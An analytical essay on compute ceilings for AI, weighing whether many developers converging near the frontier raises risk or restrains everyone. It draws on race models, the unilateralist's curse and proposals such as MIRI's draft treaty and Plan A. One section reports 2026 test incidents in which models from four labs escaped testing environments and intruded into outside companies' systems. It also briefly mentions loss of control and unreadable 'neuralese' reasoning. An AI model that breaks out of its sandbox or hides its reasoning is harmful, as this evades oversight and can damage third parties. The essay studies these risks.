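# When many AI developers reach the same compute ceiling: proliferation risk or stable balance

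## How a compute ceiling brings AI developers level

A compute ceiling is a binding upper limit on the computing power that developers may use to train or improve an AI model. Its advocates usually want to slow the most advanced developers until work on safety catches up. But a ceiling holds back only those who have reached it. Others can keep growing, so after some years many companies and states could own models of about the same strength, all just under the limit. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether that would be dangerous or stabilising. Much depends on how quickly and how fully the others catch up, which in turn depends on what exactly the ceiling limits.

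### Training compute and capability

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which computers adjust repeatedly until the model predicts its training data well. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. This total is roughly analogous to the distance a car has travelled, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, while FLOP per second is a speed. A chip that can perform 10^15 operations a second, but in practice manages 40% of that, would need about 7,900 years to perform 10^26 operations. About 29,000 such chips would need 100 days.

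Compute has tracked capability because a model's error in predicting unfamiliar text falls along a smooth curve as developers increase training compute, data and the number of weights together. Researchers call these empirical patterns scaling laws. Practical abilities improve less smoothly. Early versions of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and then performance jumped well above chance at around 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring. Whatever the cause, training compute is a fair guide to a model's general strength but a poor guide to any particular skill. Developers have relied heavily on the general relation, increasing the compute behind notable models four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024.

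A rule that fixes compute does not fix capability, because algorithmic progress lets developers reach the same capability with less compute. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that this progress has been equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months, or increasing it about 2.5-fold a year.

A ceiling also has to define which compute counts. Most published estimates cover only the final run of pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from a broad mass of data. The EU's AI Act counts more, including the compute used to generate artificial training data and to fine-tune the model later. A ceiling probably needs the broader count, because developers could get around a limit on pre-training alone by moving the work into later stages.

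### What a ceiling can limit

The simplest compute ceiling is a fixed number of FLOP. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in the United States in September 2026, contains one. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* that the bill would pause systems that take more than 10^25 operations to train until a federal safety and review process is running. The draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley, also relies on a fixed limit.

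A limit can instead rise on a schedule. The best-known suggestion is "0.2 OOMs a year", where an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten. The largest permitted run would grow by about 58% a year (10^0.2 ≈ 1.58), from 10^24 FLOP in 2022 to 10^25 in 2027 and 10^26 in 2032. Its proponent modelled it on the 2°C climate target, a single number around which governments and companies could coordinate. One reason to let the limit rise is that chips keep improving, so a fixed limit would leave a growing stock of computing power outside frontier training and available to anyone who decided to break the rule. At 0.2 OOMs a year, the limit would double every eighteen months, slightly faster than the traditional two-year doubling of transistors on a chip.

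A capability limit applies to the finished model, however its developer built it. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, proposes "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", with proof of adequate safeguards before each further step. It gives no number, but suggests perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better), as the main yardstick. Perplexity restates the prediction error that the scaling laws describe, so a limit on it would constrain both compute and methods. It is less clear whether perplexity captures the abilities that people worry about, for the reason given in the arithmetic example.

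Finally, a rule can cap the share of a company's compute that goes into making models more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026) set out such a scheme in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, written for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. Companies would log every job on their chips, classify each as capability research or other work, have an independent auditor check the split, and then publish it. In the sample disclosure, capability research drops from 64% of compute to 19%, while service to customers rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway process in which AI improves AI, by about a year. They call the estimate rough and admit that they have no crisp definition of capability research. This is a serious weakness, because a company could escape the cap by relabeling its work.

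### The calls to pace AI in 2026

These designs belong to a wider campaign to "pace the frontier". *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase to mean moderating when AIs above a given level of capability appear. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools for doing this. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, joined the call in an essay that September. A month later, more than two dozen academics proposed that chipmakers switch to chips that can run existing models but are impractical for training new ones (Nautilus, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*).

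Company heads ask for less than the academics do. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" and says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. His outline for legislation includes a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a powerful new model to develop its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. A waiting period slows the leader but doesn't set a level at which it must stop. OpenAI wants many companies to succeed and no single one to win.

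No binding ceiling is in force as of December 2026. Nautilus reports that the US and Chinese governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, and the Sanders–Casar bill remains in committee, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Sanders intends to revive it in the new Congress in January. President Trump opposes binding rules, and Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, points out that overriding his veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. Some laws, such as the EU's AI Act, do set compute thresholds, but a developer who crosses one takes on duties such as reporting and evaluation and may keep training. Individual companies have also held back voluntarily. Anthropic, for example, postponed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks. Such a delay is hard to sustain because rivals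 can use the time to release something better. No one has yet observed developers drawing level under a ceiling, so the case that they would rests on projection.

### The catch-up arithmetic

Suppose the ceiling is fixed at 10^26 FLOP and the leader has reached it. Suppose also that the followers' largest training runs grow fivefold a year, the upper end of the historical range. The time a follower needs to reach the ceiling is then

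years = log(ceiling ÷ follower's largest run) ÷ log(yearly growth).

A follower at 10^25 FLOP reaches the ceiling in log 10 ÷ log 5, or about 1.4 years. One at 10^24 FLOP takes log 100 ÷ log 5, or about 2.9 years. Because growth compounds, a hundredfold deficit takes twice as long to close as a tenfold one.

Methods also improve during this time. If better methods triple what a given amount of compute can do each year, and a follower's raw compute grows fivefold a year, its effective compute (raw compute multiplied by the gain in methods since the start) grows fifteenfold a year. The follower then matches the model the leader had on the first day much sooner than it would with more raw compute alone.

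| Follower's largest run at the start | Reaches the ceiling in raw compute | Matches the leader's starting model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 1.4 years | 0.85 years |
| 10^24 FLOP | 2.9 years | 1.7 years |

The last column overstates the convergence because it assumes the leader keeps its original model. The ceiling stops the leader from using more compute, but the leader can still train a new model with better methods. When the first follower matches the old model, after 0.85 years, the leader's effective compute has grown about 2.5-fold, so the follower is still behind the new model by that factor. If both developers have equally good methods, the gap closes only when their raw compute is equal, at 1.4 years. By then each can train a model that would have taken about 4.8 × 10^26 FLOP at the start.

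The gap also looks different when measured in time. If the leader grew at the same fifteenfold rate before it hit the ceiling, the first follower begins 0.85 years behind. That lag stays the same for the next ten months, because the follower is repeating the leader's earlier climb while the leader moves on more slowly. It then disappears over the following seven months. Someone judging by release dates alone could therefore think for most of a year that the ceiling was not bringing developers level.

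A fixed FLOP limit removes the advantage of a larger training run but leaves any advantage from better research, and developers at the ceiling probably won't have equally good methods. A follower that reaches the ceiling with methods a year out of date has only a third of the leader's effective compute. That gap will last as long as the leader keeps its methods secret and both improve at the same pace. The leader may well improve faster, because a limit on the size of a single run still lets it use the rest of its chips for experiments.

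A fixed compute ceiling also lets capability rise. If methods become three times as efficient each year, the best model permitted after one year would have required 3 × 10^26 FLOP with the starting methods, and the best after three years would have required 2.7 × 10^27. The compute needed to reproduce a given model falls at the same rate, so after three years about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP would be enough for a model that once needed the whole allowance. Regulators who want to hold capability steady would have to keep lowering the limit, and each reduction would bring more developers under the rule.

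The other designs give different results with the same numbers. If the limit rises by 58% a year and the leader keeps pace with it, the follower at 10^25 FLOP needs about two years to match the leader's raw compute, instead of 1.4. Under a fixed capability limit set at the level of the leader's starting model, the follower actually catches up in 0.85 years, because the leader may not use its better methods to move ahead. This design levels developers most completely, and the compute needed to join the top group falls by two-thirds every year. A cap on the share of compute used for research may not level developers at all. If every company obeys the same 15% cap, one with ten times the chips keeps ten times the research compute, and followers gain on it only if they are exempt or already use less than the cap allows.

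The example assumes that the followers' growth doesn't depend on the leader's, which may be its weakest assumption. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing US companies would also slow Chinese ones, because Chinese developers would have weaker American models to learn from and less worth stealing. If so, the fivefold and threefold rates would fall once the leader stopped.

### The terms of the dispute

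Convergence occurs when a compute ceiling holds the leaders in place and followers narrow the gap. It increases the number of near-frontier developers, which are companies, states or laboratories whose best model is the strongest in existence or only months behind it. A related idea in international politics is polarity, the number of great powers in a system, which can be one (unipolar), two (bipolar) or several (multipolar). The analogy with AI is loose, since a strong model does not give a company an army or territory, and several near-frontier companies may answer to one government.

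Breakout occurs when a developer starts training above the ceiling, secretly or openly. Breakout time is the time between deciding to break the ceiling and having a decisively stronger model. The offence-defence balance describes whether a technology makes attack easier relative to protection, or the reverse. For instance, a model that is good at finding software flaws helps both intruders exploit them and engineers repair them, and the balance depends on which group gains more.

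People who fear proliferation argue that each additional developer near the frontier is another possible source of misuse, accidents and rule-breaking. Supporters of parity think developers of roughly equal strength restrain one another, so that no company or state can gain a decisive advantage. Others would deliberately keep a few developers ahead of the rest, to avoid both proliferation and dominance by a single developer.

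## The case that more developers near the frontier mean more danger

In the case against convergence, each extra developer adds to the risks of misuse, accidents and breakout in different ways. Misuse is the use of a model to cause harm, for example by attacking computer systems or designing a biological weapon. Each developer chooses its own safeguards and customers, so a malicious user only needs to find the laxest one. In an accident, a developer loses control of its model, perhaps because the model is misaligned (it pursues goals that its developers did not intend). Every developer that trains a strong model adds a separate chance of an accident. Anyone with enough chips could break out, but a developer already at the ceiling has the staff and methods to gain the most from doing so.

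The newcomers may also be less careful than the leaders. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 survey that counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks) in 37 countries. Several belonged to people who dismissed safety concerns. Most of the 72 were probably far from the frontier, so the count doesn't predict how many developers would reach a compute ceiling. The greater concern is that a team that ignores safety can move faster and so may reach the ceiling before its careful rivals.

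Extra rivals can also change how existing developers behave. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes two teams that understand the dangers but still move resources from safety to capability, because each wants to beat the other. If one of them is a military or terrorist organisation, it might deploy its system in a desperate attempt to overthrow its competitors by force.

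### The chance of at least one failure

Suppose each of n developers has the same probability p of causing a disaster in a given year, and that their failures are independent. One developer gets through the year safely with probability 1 − p, and all n do so with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one fails is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p is 1% a year, the combined risk in one year is 1 − 0.99^3, or about 3%, with three developers and 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%, with thirty. Multiplying the number of years has the same effect as multiplying the number of developers, which matters for a ceiling that is supposed to last a long time. Over ten years, the risk reaches 26% with three developers and 95% with thirty.

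Developers will not all be equally careful. When their probabilities of failure differ, the chance of at least one failure is one minus the product of their separate chances of staying safe. With three developers at 1% and a fourth at 20%, that chance is 22%. The fourth developer adds nearly as much risk as 27 more developers at 1% would. How careful each new developer is may therefore matter more to a regulator than how many developers there are.

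Independence is the more doubtful assumption. Developers train on similar data, hire from the same pool of researchers and buy from the same suppliers, so one mistake can affect many of them. If c is the probability of a shared event that makes every developer fail, and q is the probability that a developer fails independently, the chance of at least one failure among n developers becomes 1 − (1 − c)(1 − q)^n. In the table, each developer's total risk stays at 1% a year, and only the portion due to the shared event varies.

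| Part of each developer's risk that is shared | 3 developers | 30 developers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0% | 26% |
| Half | 2.0% | 14% |
| Nine-tenths | 1.2% | 3.9% |
| All | 1.0% | 1.0% |

If all the risk is shared, adding developers does not change the chance of a disaster, but it makes the disaster larger. Thirty developers, each with a 1% annual chance of failure, produce an average of 0.3 failures a year however correlated their risks are, and a shared cause concentrates those failures in fewer, worse years. This is better if a single loss of control would be an irreversible catastrophe, and worse if the world could absorb one serious breach but not thirty at once.

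### The unilateralist's curse

The same formula applies to decisions as well as mishaps. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members all want only what is best for everyone and can each take a certain step alone. Each member estimates the step's value, with some error. If the step is harmful, only one member has to mistakenly judge it beneficial for the harm to happen, and a larger group is more likely to contain such a member.

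Their model assumes that no agent is selfish or biased. Let V* be the true value of the step, and let each agent's estimate be V* plus a random error whose cumulative distribution is F. When V* is negative, an agent wrongly judges the step worthwhile with probability p = 1 − F(−V*), and the chance that at least one of N agents does so is again 1 − (1 − p)^N. If the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and the true value is −1, then p is about 16%. The chance that at least one agent makes this mistake is roughly 50% with four agents and more than 99% with thirty.

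Breakout fits this pattern well. A developer at the ceiling might believe that its next model would be safe, or that a rival is about to cheat and the world would be better off if that rival did not win. Bostrom and colleagues recount a case similar to the fear of a rival. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat saw that uranium fission could lead to an explosion of unprecedented power, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. After the war began he thought Germany was likely working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues and set off the British atomic project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

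The curse also has a reverse form, in which any member can spoil something that requires everyone. For example, a treaty that must bind every country with enough chips may fail if one of them refuses.

Agents can reduce the curse by sharing their evidence before acting, or by each requiring a higher estimate of an action's value before going ahead. In one version of the model, where the true value is random with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the best threshold rises from 0.54 with two agents to 1 with four. Agents can also defer to an institution. *The Unilateralist's Curse*, an earlier working paper (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), recommends following existing laws or customs where universal deference would lift the curse, with the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". A compute ceiling could be such a law, but it would remove the problem only for developers who obey it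 even when convinced it is mistaken, or who expect others to catch and stop them if they break it.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to the paper, cites the paper's own concession that past experience does not clearly favour conformity. People who acted without general consent have often done good. The assumption that developers err independently is also too strong, because they read much of the same research and would share many errors. But few of the past cases involved irreversible steps, for which the curse is most serious.

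### Racing to be first

So far p has been a fixed property of each developer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) instead models developers who choose how much risk to run in response to one another. It assumes that the first team to build a true AI gains enormously, and derives how much safety each team gives up to be first.

Each of n teams has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ. It then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, calculated as skill minus safety, wins. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level, because the winner's AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

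A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. Dropping all precautions adds exactly 1 to a team's score, so μ, the spread in skill, measures how much skill matters compared with recklessness. When μ is 6, the spread is six times what a team can gain by dropping all precautions.

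In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the gain is εse/μ. The loss is the extra chance of disaster in the cases where the team would have won anyway, which is ε/n. Teams stop lowering safety when the gain equals the loss, at s = μ/(en), or at full safety if that exceeds 1. Doubling the number of teams halves the safety level, because each team is less likely to win and so its own corner-cutting is less likely to cause a disaster.

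When everyone's skill is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety depends on its lead over the runner-up. It chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, where Δ is the gap in skill and e is the enmity between teams, or full safety if the gap is larger than e. With enmity at 0.5, a lead of 0.4 gives a 20% chance of disaster, while a lead of 0.1 gives 80%. A small lead is dangerous because the runner-up could overtake by taking slightly more risk, so the leader has to take enough risk itself to make that unattractive.

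In the remaining case each team knows its own skill but not its rivals', and Armstrong and colleagues find that weaker teams take more risk. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when enmity is 0.5:

| Importance of skill (μ) | Whose skill each team knows | 2 teams | 5 teams | 30 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's | 0% | 60% | 93% |
| 1 | Its own | 56% | 72% | 94% |
| 1 | Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 94% |
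| 6 | Nobody's | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| 6 | Its own | 2.1% | 0.5% | 63% |
| 6 | Everyone's | 8.1% | 19% | 64% |

More teams generally mean more danger, but a few extra teams can reduce it when skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own skill. Going from two teams to five then cuts the risk from 2.1% to 0.5%, because only weak teams skimp on safety and the winner among five is less likely to be weak. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the effect with two teams and five. But each team also becomes more reckless as rivals multiply, and with the same settings the risk is 3.8% for ten teams and 63% for thirty. The exception therefore gives little reassurance about a world with dozens of near-frontier developers.

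Information about developers' capabilities poses a harder problem for supporters of a ceiling. In the model, the risk is never higher when teams know nobody's skill, including their own, than when they know more. Inspectors who check compliance will learn a good deal about what each developer can do, and some of this will probably reach the others. The model implies that such findings should be kept confidential when enmity is high.

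### When there is no finishing line

A ceiling removes the prize this model depends on. If the permitted models are too weak to be transformative and everyone obeys the rule, a team gains nothing by cutting precautions, so in equilibrium every team takes full precautions, however many teams there are. Later race models often have a finish line too. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020), two teams decide each round whether to follow safety precautions, and the race continues until at least one team completes a set number of steps.

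That later model does contain an incentive that would remain under a ceiling. In every round the teams divide a market in proportion to their speed, so a team that skips precautions earns more, unless customers discover this and refuse its product. Companies at a ceiling would still compete for customers this way. They would have less reason to risk everything on one AI system, but they could still release products too early.

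The finishing line could also return if better methods made a permitted model transformative, if a developer broke out of the agreement and forced the rest to respond, or if the agreement ended. By then, years under a ceiling would have brought many teams to nearly the same level, and they would have learned a lot about one another from inspections. That is close to the worst starting position in the model. The years of cooperation might also have reduced enmity, which lowers the risk in every version of the model. It seems hard to say which effect would be larger.

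### A commercial prize and a shared hazard

A more recent model drops the winner-take-all assumption. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) studies companies that compete for commercial leadership when a catastrophe at any one of them would ruin them all. Each company chooses what share of its compute to devote to capability research. Arriving first improves a company's odds of becoming the leader but doesn't guarantee it. Going slowly lets more safety knowledge build up before models become dangerous.

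Gan asks how much a month of delay must reduce the hazard before a company accepts it. He calls this amount the hurdle. Under a common rule that binds everyone, it is just the monthly discount rate r, which he sets at 0.25%. For a company racing against N − 1 others it is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where κ measures how far a month's head start improves the odds of winning and π is the prize's share of everything at stake. The first term contains N because each company counts only its own part of the harm that its speed may cause. The second contains N − 1 because each rival is someone from whom it can take the prize. With three companies the hurdle is about 8.3%, or 33 times the figure under the common rule.

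The outcomes below cover a "takeoff period", which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field.

| Companies | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
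| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not forecasts. Gan takes the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project and fits κ so that three companies spend half their compute on research. When he starts from 25% instead, the difference between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If takeoff at full speed would last less than about 13 months, he can't fit the model to the assumed research share.

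The table also assumes that adding a company leaves the industry's total hazard unchanged at a given pace of research. This isolates the effect of rivalry, but people who fear proliferation expect each newcomer to add a hazard of its own. Gan also models the case where each newcomer does. Competition for the prize is then strongest with three companies and weakens beyond that, so each company may slow down as more join. But total risk still rises with the number of companies in the cases he calculates, which cover one to five.

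The number of companies largely stops mattering while they all obey a common rule. But each is still tempted to cheat, since secretly speeding up would improve its odds of winning the prize. With thirty companies, Gan's formulas give a racing hurdle of about 27% a month if total hazard is fixed, and about 2.7% if each company adds its own hazard. So having many companies at the ceiling could make cheating either more or less attractive than it is with three, depending on which assumption is closer to true.

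One of Gan's results cuts against the proliferation argument. If every company published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace of the common rule. Rivalry is dangerous because companies hope to gain a lead, and they would lose that hope if they stayed completely level. But Gan acknowledges that companies publish late and leave things out. He also summarises work by Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to hold back. Armstrong and colleagues found roughly the opposite about secrecy. The results probably differ because Fudenberg and Koh study firms that are trying to sustain restraint, which requires each to see what the other is doing.

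### The test incidents of 2026

There is little evidence about actual failures, but some emerged in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed, over about seven weeks, that their models had entered outside systems during security tests. Anthropic reported intrusions at three organisations and OpenAI reported one into a website, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*. Meta's case involved one other company, as Claims Journal's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) reported in August. Google was the last to disclose, and its three intrusions took place in May, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. Google maintains that the intrusions did no harm to the companies, and that they were not misalignment because the model stopped each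 time.

Four leading developers had intrusions in one year, but the cases were not independent, so they don't show that p is very high. Irregular, an Israeli start-up that assesses models before release, worked with all four companies, and an error in its test settings gave the models access to the internet. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports Irregular's position that the four breaches were a single issue. The company made the same point about the Google case in a statement quoted in TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*. If Irregular is right, the year produced one failure that affected four developers, and the formula for independent failures does not apply.

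The shared error created the opening, but what happened next depended partly on the individual model. Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, told The Indian Express that the models made matters worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. TechRadar contrasts Google's model, which stopped, with those of the other developers. Engadget also mentions intrusions by OpenAI's agents at RubyGems, a community-run software service, and at Hugging Face. It lists these apart from the tests at Irregular, so they may be separate failures, though OpenAI is already in the count of developers.

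If thirty developers had used the same testing company, the chance of at least one intrusion would have been hardly any greater, but the same mistake could have led to many more intrusions. New entrants might well rely on a few specialist firms, because building a testing team is expensive. A shared fault can also last for some time. Google's intrusions happened in May, but Irregular did not notify the developers until late July.

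We can't estimate p from these incidents. Irregular had instructed the models to carry out attacks, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how they would act in ordinary use. All four developers were also established leaders, so the incidents don't show whether followers would do worse, which is the most important question for convergence.

### A ceiling low enough to be harmless

For thirty developers to pose no more combined risk than three developers at 1% each, each of the thirty has to bring its own risk down to about 0.1%. One way to achieve this is to set the ceiling so low that a model just beneath it can't do much harm. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, takes this approach. It would ban training runs above 10^24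 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs would need neither. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious limit because, as they admit, nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous.

The limit of 10^24 FLOP is well below what developers have already used. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10^24. Many organisations could reach the limit. About 290 chips of the kind described earlier could complete a run of that size in 100 days, and they would cost roughly $9 million at the draft's prices. With so many developers at the limit, the draft would be safe only if none of them had a dangerous model.

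The draft would also stop followers from catching up with the present leaders. It bans new training above the limit but lets people keep using existing models, so a country without a model trained with 10^25 FLOP could not train one, while countries that already had such models would keep them. This may give the countries left behind a reason to stay out of the agreement. The dangers of today's larger models, including misuse, would also remain.

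Better methods would gradually weaken this limit, as they would any fixed limit, so Scher and colleagues also want to ban research that advances general AI, with exceptions for narrow uses such as self-driving cars. They also worry about sudden jumps. The transformer, the design behind current language models, brought a gain of about 7.2-fold on its own, and another jump like that could come with little warning. A quite different approach to AI might need far less compute. They think the ban is enforceable because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research, so governments could rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

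The agreement would also require any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s, a leading AI chip in 2025, to sit in a monitored facility. Sixteen of the chips in the example above would need about eighteen days to reach 10^22 FLOP and five years to reach 10^24, so an unmonitored cluster could not easily cross the main limit. The United States and China would lead the agreement, but it would have to cover every country. Scher and colleagues think a pause by the United States alone might last six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and a pause by only the two countries would probably last a couple of years before somebody else caught up.

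Under such an agreement, the world would give up the benefits of better models, perhaps for decades, and the United States would give up its lead. Industry and investors would lose money. Inspections could leak secrets, and an authoritarian government could abuse the power to track chips and question researchers. Scher and colleagues concede these objections but reply that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that societies do not accept a risk close to that from nuclear power or other dangerous industries. They also argue that without an agreement, between one and ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence, which would carry its own risk of authoritarianism. They reject waiting until the danger is clearer, because developers cannot reliably predict when a model will acquire dangerous abilities, and once such a model exists, governments must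 control its use as well as its training.

People who want a slow, supervised advance instead of a halt raise a narrower objection. They think somewhat stronger models could do much of the research needed to make AI safe, and that a halt lasting decades would probably collapse before that research was finished. Scher and colleagues answer that early models of this kind may be unable to solve the safety problem, and that nobody would have good reason to trust the ones that seemed able to.

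The reply about extinction is persuasive only to someone who thinks the chance of extinction is anywhere near 10%. Someone who puts it at one in ten thousand would find it absurd to give up so many of AI's benefits, and might prefer a ceiling high enough to preserve most of them. But under that ceiling, the risk from each developer may no longer be negligible, so the number of developers would again affect the total risk.

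## The case that rough parity restrains everyone

Supporters of convergence worry most about a developer with no equals. If one company or government had the only very strong models, nobody else could check how it used them, even if it never had an accident. The most detailed proposal built on this worry is Plan A, published in July 2026 in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence (AI that is smarter than people in every way) and put it off until 2040. Meanwhile, dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. In the post that launched the scenario, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) recommend it as the least bad plan they know of, but don't predict that it will happen. Their estimates of the chance that governments will do something similar range from 5% to 20%, according to 80,000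 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with co-author Daniel Kokotajlo.

### How Plan A brings developers level

The plan has four principles. Governments prohibit rapid, AI-driven acceleration of AI research, companies publish their research, and other companies and countries get the chance to catch up. If the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the computing power the other has built since the deal began, an arrangement known as mutually assured compute destruction. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that catching up needs no separate rule, because it follows from slower progress and open research.

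Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, describes a slowdown in which the two governments would bring almost all AI chips into data centres that both can audit. They would limit the capabilities of models trained there and raise the limit together, at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would stop raising it at roughly the level of the best human experts and use those models to work on safety. A capability limit equalises developers more completely than any other design, and a halt of several years would also give slower developers time to catch up.

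Open research addresses the advantage that a developer can still gain from better methods under a compute ceiling. *AI 2040 transparency plan*, a supplement to the scenario, describes its authors' preferred version, "total research transparency". Companies would train models in research data centres, separate from the ones that serve customers, and make nearly all their code, experiments and training records public. Anyone could buy compute in the research data centres and study the newest models with the same access as the companies' own researchers. The weights, much of the training data and a few other sensitive items would stay inside those data centres.

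The proposal would protect the weights by capping outgoing data at about one megabyte a second. At that rate, someone could still copy out a model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, in about twelve days. The cap therefore needs other protections alongside it, such as the public copy of everything that goes out.

Publication wouldn't fully equalize methods, because some improvements consist of large datasets that developers keep in-house. As a very rough guess, the authors expect 67% of algorithmic progress to leak to secret projects under total transparency. The figure is 47% if researchers work behind a security boundary and auditors publish edited reports, and 14% if the researchers may not leave. Suppose that better methods triple what a given amount of compute can do each year, and that a follower receives two-thirds of this progress (on a logarithmic scale) but discovers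 nothing itself. Its methods then improve about 2.1-fold a year, and the leader's advantage grows by a factor of 1.4 each year. This is close to a worst case for lawful followers, who could also do their own research and rent compute next to the leaders.

The plan would leave compute unequal. Kokotajlo says the United States would give up its lead in algorithms but lock in some of its lead in chips. China would gain from the algorithmic concession, which is one reason he thinks it might sign. Developers could then have equally good models while some ran many more copies than others.

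Plan A also changes the proliferation argument, because its dozens of companies would train their models at shared sites, supervised by American and Chinese auditors. Outsiders could use the models but not obtain the weights, so a terrorist group could not undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. Kokotajlo would rely on those refusals and on heavy spending to protect society against attacks, though he admits this is his least satisfying answer.

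### What parity is meant to prevent

The argument for parity assumes that AIs will eventually run most of the economy and the armed forces, so whoever controls the AIs will hold most of the power. The AI Futures Project expects that the winner of an unrestrained race, if it kept control of its AIs, would be a tiny group or even one person. For some months, that group or person would command the only superintelligences, and some of the options those AIs offered would amount to taking over the world.

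A temporary lead also gives a country a reason to use it. Kokotajlo argues that a country with the only advanced AI could destroy its competitors, and would feel pressure to do so before they caught up. Countries that are behind may consider war while they can still fight one. Parity weakens both motives, because no country has a brief advantage to use or faces imminent defeat. This seems a better argument for parity than a general dislike of monopoly, because even a leader with decent aims would see its advantage slipping away.

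Power could also concentrate more slowly, through money. If a handful of companies supply the AIs that do most of the work, most income will flow to those companies, and perhaps to one country. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks the control of advanced AI by very few people among the most pressing problems in the world, but acknowledges high uncertainty about the problem's scope and what would help.

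Kokotajlo thinks his plan would leave power less concentrated than it would be under the default course or the other plans his group compared, though he does not think it would be less concentrated than it is today. One of the other plans is a complete halt to large-scale AI research, which he is sympathetic to but fears would not outlast a change of government.

### From parity to restraint

The case for expecting restraint depends on a chain of four claims, each with its own assumptions, because having equal models doesn't restrain anyone by itself.

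**A small lead yields little while progress is fairly slow.** If methods become three times as efficient each year, a three-month lead multiplies effective compute by about 1.3. If AI researchers made ten years of that progress in one, the same lead would multiply it by about 16. Parity between developers a few months apart therefore depends on the ban on rapid acceleration.

Publishing research makes even a small lead less attractive. *AI 2040 transparency plan* gives the example of "neuralese", a possible design in which a model reasons in internal representations that people cannot read. Many researchers would be sorry to lose models that reason in readable text, but each company has an incentive to explore neuralese in case a rival does so first. If all research were public, each company would see any serious attempt by a rival and would have to share whatever it gained from its own attempts.

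The claim assumes that power grows roughly in step with capability. It would fail if one skill were decisive, such as the ability to disable every rival's data centres, because a few weeks' lead might then be enough to overpower the others. The compute ceiling would have to be too low for any such skill to develop, and developers cannot reliably predict when one will appear.

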